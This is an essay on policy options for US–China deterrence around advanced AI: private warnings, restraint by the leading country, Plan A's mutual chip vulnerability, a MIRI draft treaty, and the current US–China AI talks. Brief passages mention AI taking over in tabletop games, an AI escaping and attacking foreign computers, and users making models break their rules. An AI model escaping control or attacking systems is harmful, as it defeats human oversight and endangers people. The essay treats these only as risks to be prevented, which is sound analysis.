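Archives can sometimes reveal a deterrence success that nobody could have counted at the time. Throughout 1949, fear of American intervention helped stop Stalin from approving an invasion of South Korea, even though the United States had drawn no line there and had no settled plan to fight. Historians know about Stalin's refusals only because the Soviet archives opened more than forty years later, and they had a reason to look only because he eventually approved the invasion.

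## Private warnings, restraint and agreed limits as alternatives

Historical evidence does not settle whether declaring a red line makes war more or less likely, but a government worried about a rival's AI programme has other choices. It could warn the rival privately. If it is ahead, it could try to convince the rival that it won't abuse its lead. Or the two countries could accept the same limit, either by each making its chips easy for the other to destroy or by signing a treaty that its members would enforce.

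### Private warnings

An American president could send an envoy to give Beijing a red line privately instead of declaring it in public. The Chinese government could then keep its laboratories below the limit without publicly giving way.

Avoiding public humiliation could make a rival much more willing to back down. In the earlier example, crossing the line was worth 10 to the rival if no strike followed and −40 if one did, so it stopped if it put the chance of a strike above 20%. Suppose its leaders would also lose 10 in prestige by obeying a public ultimatum. They would then stop only if they put the chance above 40%. A private warning spares them that loss, so the threshold stays at 20% and the warning can work even if it is half as believable. Shuhei Kurizaki reached a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Efficient Secrecy* (2007). A private threat may be less credible than a public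 one but just as effective, because the target can back down without political damage at home.

A private warning commits the president less than a public one, since voters can't punish a leader for abandoning a threat they never heard. If these audience costs are as small as the evidence suggests, losing some commitment matters little when the alternative is nuclear war. A bigger problem is that fewer people hear a private warning. Chinese companies might not learn of the limit until their own government told them, and America's allies might contradict it without knowing.

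Private messages can also be vague or change along the way. Zhou Enlai's warning of October 1950 had become more precise by the time it reached Washington, and Roosevelt's warning to Japan in August 1941 didn't say what he would do.

A private promise not to attack a rival that complies is even harder to believe than a private threat. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls private diplomatic assurances "cheap talk" because a state gives up nothing by making them. Regular meetings are still useful because each side can learn whether the other believes its promises and whether the other is considering an attack.

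A private warning, like a public one, could frighten a government into striking first by showing that an attack is possible. But without a public demanding a response, that government has more time to ask what the warning meant. The government that sent the warning can also make it public later, whereas it can't quietly withdraw a public threat.

### Restraint by the country in the lead

In their February 2026 paper, Patell and Guest consider how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would never use AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained a decisive advantage. They call such a use of AI "trampling". They recommend restraint for America's own sake, since a war with a country nearly as strong would do the United States enormous harm even if it won.

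An American promise of restraint doesn't have to be completely convincing to prevent a strike. Suppose Beijing sees an 80% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would get it if so, and an 80% chance that the United States would then use it against China. The chance of all three is 45%. If China would suffer a loss of 60 in that case and a loss of 20 from striking first, its expected loss from waiting is 27, so it strikes. If American restraint lowered the last probability from 80% to 50%, the overall chance would fall to 28% and the expected loss from waiting to about 17, so China would wait.

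Patell and Guest see two obstacles to making even a partial promise believable. A penalty that looks severe today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Intentions also change, because presidents leave office and power may corrupt those who stay.

Their model has three steps. The leading country signals restraint, the rival decides whether to attack, and if it doesn't, the leader gets a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Suppose that exploiting it is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. If the penalty for breaking a public promise is 15, the aggressive government still gains 85. Giving up 15 in advance to show good faith doesn't help either, because an aggressive government has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early war and will give up the same amount. The penalty for breaking the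 promise would have to be at least 100 to change the aggressive government's choice. American voters seem unlikely to impose such a penalty on a president who broke a promise to China and made the United States dominant.

The paper considers measures that Washington could begin soon, followed by three much more speculative ones.

| Measure | What would make it believable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
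| Diplomacy | Consistent messages over many years | Talk is cheap |
| Respect for other countries' sovereignty in the documents that define how AI models should behave | Audits, and a public process for changing the rules | Users can often make models break their rules |
| Chips that block especially threatening abilities | Limits built into the hardware | Years away; ordinary research could still produce weapons |
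| Officials with a record of restraint | Careers that foreigners can examine | People may change once they have more power |
| Stricter oversight of secret weapons programmes | Fuller reports to Congress; a vow to use AI-derived weapons only against aggression | May suggest that such weapons are coming |
| More congressional control over first strikes and covert action | Laws that require consultation beforehand | A quick attack by machines might escape the legal definition of war |
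| Escrow: assets held by a third party | The United States loses them if it breaks its promise | It might take them back by force |
| Active shields: weapons that work only in defence | Inspection of most of the arsenal | Either side might deceive the sensors |
| Automatic shutdown of key American systems after an American first strike | A trigger that needs no political decision | A false alarm could set it off |

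Escrow might be feasible. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. Automatic punishment has a rough precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which one participant's complaint would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

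A White House promise might not be enough if it did not bind companies. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts consistently linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, to American state power.

Patell and Guest conclude that no single measure would suffice but that several together might. If adversaries were sure that the United States would get a decisive advantage and use it against them, reassuring them would be very difficult and might require technical breakthroughs. If adversaries were unsure, as they probably are, restraint could do much more. Patell and Guest don't claim that it is the best way to avoid war, and they think Washington would be very unlikely to accept the speculative measures today.

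Restraint directly addresses a rival's fear of domination, which is its strongest motive to strike first. But it includes no threat, so it does nothing to stop the rival's own programme. It also can't reassure a government that fears loss of control of AI, because an American laboratory could have an accident even if the president's intentions were peaceful.

### Plan A and chips held hostage

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* would bind both countries, unlike the same group's Plan B. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes Plan A as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 to give the world time to prepare.

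The plan begins with tracking chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, sets out three steps for doing this. The United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because few companies can design or make them. They then locate existing chips, mostly in data centres too large to hide, and trace the rest through sales records. Finally, they move the chips to licensed sites that the other country's auditors can inspect.

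The group expects this to account for about 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, and Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to develop.

Because the deal would let both countries keep building data centres, its collapse could leave them worse off than before. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says that countries a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033 because of the chips they had added. He therefore wants each country to be able to destroy whatever the other has built since the deal began, which he calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

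Kokotajlo suggests two ways to do it and would prefer to use both. New American chips could need a regular code from China to keep working, and Chinese chips a code from the United States. The countries could also put their new data centres within each other's reach, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could send troops to the other's sites. He expects that the staff would wreck the chips before the soldiers could capture them. This would be expensive, but he thinks it would be much less likely to start a world war than Chinese missiles landing outside Washington.

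This makes the threat more believable than a threat to bomb. Suppose a government would lose 50 by letting its rival build superintelligence. It would not bomb a nuclear power's home territory if that meant losing 500, but it might withhold a code if that meant losing its own new chips, worth 40. As economies came to depend on AI, though, the loss from giving up those chips would grow. The researcher Tom Davidson has warned that a country might let its rival cheat to save its own economy. Kokotajlo replies that the loss should be large, so that nobody destroys chips over a tariff. He admits that if other countries were worried but not terrified, the United States could call their bluff, and everyone else would have to hope for the best.

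In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that vulnerable data centres could invite "preemption, seizure, sabotage, or rapid destruction during a false alarm". Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive a first strike, but these data centres would be valuable and exposed, so their owners might feel they had to use them before losing them.

Kokotajlo doesn't address Friedman by name, but he has a partial answer. Laboratories would publish their research activity as it happened, so governments would have less need to guess what a rival was doing. Any country that destroyed the other's chips would also expect to lose its own. Friedman overlooks that, under this arrangement, striking first would not protect China from retaliation. If China seized the American chips in Mongolia, the United States could still disable the Chinese chips in Canada.

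A false alarm would still be dangerous, because a government that expected to lose its chips within days might use them in a final rush to build superintelligence. The United States and China might also depend on AI to different degrees. If mutual destruction did 50 units of harm to the United States and 20 to China, China might see it as a way to gain a relative advantage.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, raises this possibility and adds that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes that goes beyond verbal protest but stops short of destruction. It also points out that radar can detect incoming missiles, while governments would have to rely on disagreeing experts to warn them that AI was about to get out of control. A member of the Plan A team replied that the arrangement would still be better than the present situation, and that the team would welcome a better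 procedure.

The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop exercises, around ten of which began with the two countries already wanting a deal like Plan A. Those ten went better on average, but they skipped the hardest part, which is getting both countries to want a deal. In roughly two games, the players limited compute without making research public, a new American administration later lifted the limits, and AI took over. Friedman notes that the group itself estimates a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse.

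### A treaty backed by force

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a stricter limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

Their draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a low limit given that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. For further training of a finished model, the limit would be 10²³.

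The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Sixteen of these chips at half their maximum speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ calculations. But algorithms improve, and the authors estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, so after four years a secret training run would need only 1/81 as much. They therefore also want to ban research that would make AI more capable, and to enforce the ban with interviews, auditors inside high-risk organisations, and checks on where researchers work.

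A member that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection. Once the coalition's Executive Council approved it, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Members would also promise not to interfere with one another's satellites or hide their work from them, and to offer asylum to whistleblowers.

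An obvious weakness of the draft is that either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own laboratories, because the council must agree by consensus and they would be its first two members. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries would keep their own intelligence services, but they would again have to judge each other without access to the laboratories.

Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If these failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the forbidden work, as countries have sometimes done over breaches of arms-control agreements. The draft's article on "Protective Actions" covers the use of force. Countries outside the treaty would also face controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. To avoid arguments about intent, the draft treats any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build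 superintelligence.

A small country would probably believe this threat, because it would face both superpowers at once. The threat is much less believable against one of the superpowers. If China broke the treaty, the United States would have to decide whether to bomb a nuclear power, just as it would if it had declared a red line alone. It might also have little time to decide. The authors concede that a country that abandoned the treaty could move quickly if the chips still existed, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a decade or more.

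They also admit that neither government is worried enough to sign today, and suggest starting with measures to build trust.

### Whether a signed line is different

A red line that the United States and China both sign could set the same numerical limit as one that the United States imposes on China. The main difference is that China wouldn't fall behind by obeying it, because American laboratories would have to stop too. In the earlier example, a rival that saw a 25% chance of being attacked even if it complied would obey only if it thought crossing the line carried more than a 40% chance of a strike. If a treaty cut that 25% to 5%, the rival would obey if it thought crossing carried more than a 24% chance of a strike.

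But a treaty may also make cheating more tempting, because a secret project has no competition if everyone else has stopped. Suppose this raises the gain from crossing the line from 10 to 30. Even with the fear of being attacked at 5%, the rival would obey only if it saw at least a 46% chance of a strike. So the treaty would deter cheating less well than the imposed line unless inspections made cheats much more likely to be caught.

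Inspections also help when nobody has cheated. In the earlier example of an intelligence service watching for violations, only 27% of its alarms were real. If inspectors who were right 95% of the time visited the site and found nothing, the chance of a violation would fall to 2%, and the government could stand down. A government that had declared a red line unilaterally would have no right to send inspectors.

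Signing an AI treaty doesn't solve the commitment problem, because a future president could leave it, as Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. For a country that never signed, the treaty would still be a red line imposed by others, but one backed by more countries.

| Course | Credibility of the threat | Assurance | Motive to strike first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public line declared by one country | Higher than with silence, unless bluffing is common | Weak, because only the rival has to stop | Grows if the rival distrusts the assurance |
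| Private warning | Somewhat lower, but the rival can give way more easily | Weak unless a concession comes with it | Similar, with less public pressure to respond |
| Restraint by the leader | No threat | Stronger if breaking the promise is costly | Falls if the rival mainly fears domination |
| Mutual vulnerability of chips | Higher than for bombing, but falls as economies depend more on AI | Stronger, because both are exposed | Less fear of being left behind, more danger from false alarms |
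| Treaty backed by force | High against small countries, doubtful against a superpower | Strongest while both comply | Falls, but returns if one side prepares to leave |

### Where American and Chinese talks stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and set up a channel for warnings, but have announced no limit on developing it. After the September 2026 summit in Washington, the White House said that the Super Intelligence Dialogue would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and that the two countries would set up a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both points but used the words "artificial intelligence", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and the State Council said it would be in November, but it is unclear whether it happened.

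Trump and Xi had already met in May. The phrase "next exchange" suggests that the two governments count an earlier conversation as the first, though the announcement doesn't give its date. New Vision's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) called the September summit "short on breakthroughs" and reported that the leaders planned to meet twice more before the end of the year.

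Governments could use the channel to send a private warning, or to ask about a suspicious data centre before anyone acted on a false alarm. How useful it is will depend on what they count as an incident. An AI system that escaped and attacked foreign computers would presumably qualify, but a laboratory about to automate its research might not, since nothing would have gone wrong yet.

A limit on development looks much further off. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said at the summit that the technology must develop under human control. Xi's statement is compatible with a limit but doesn't propose one.
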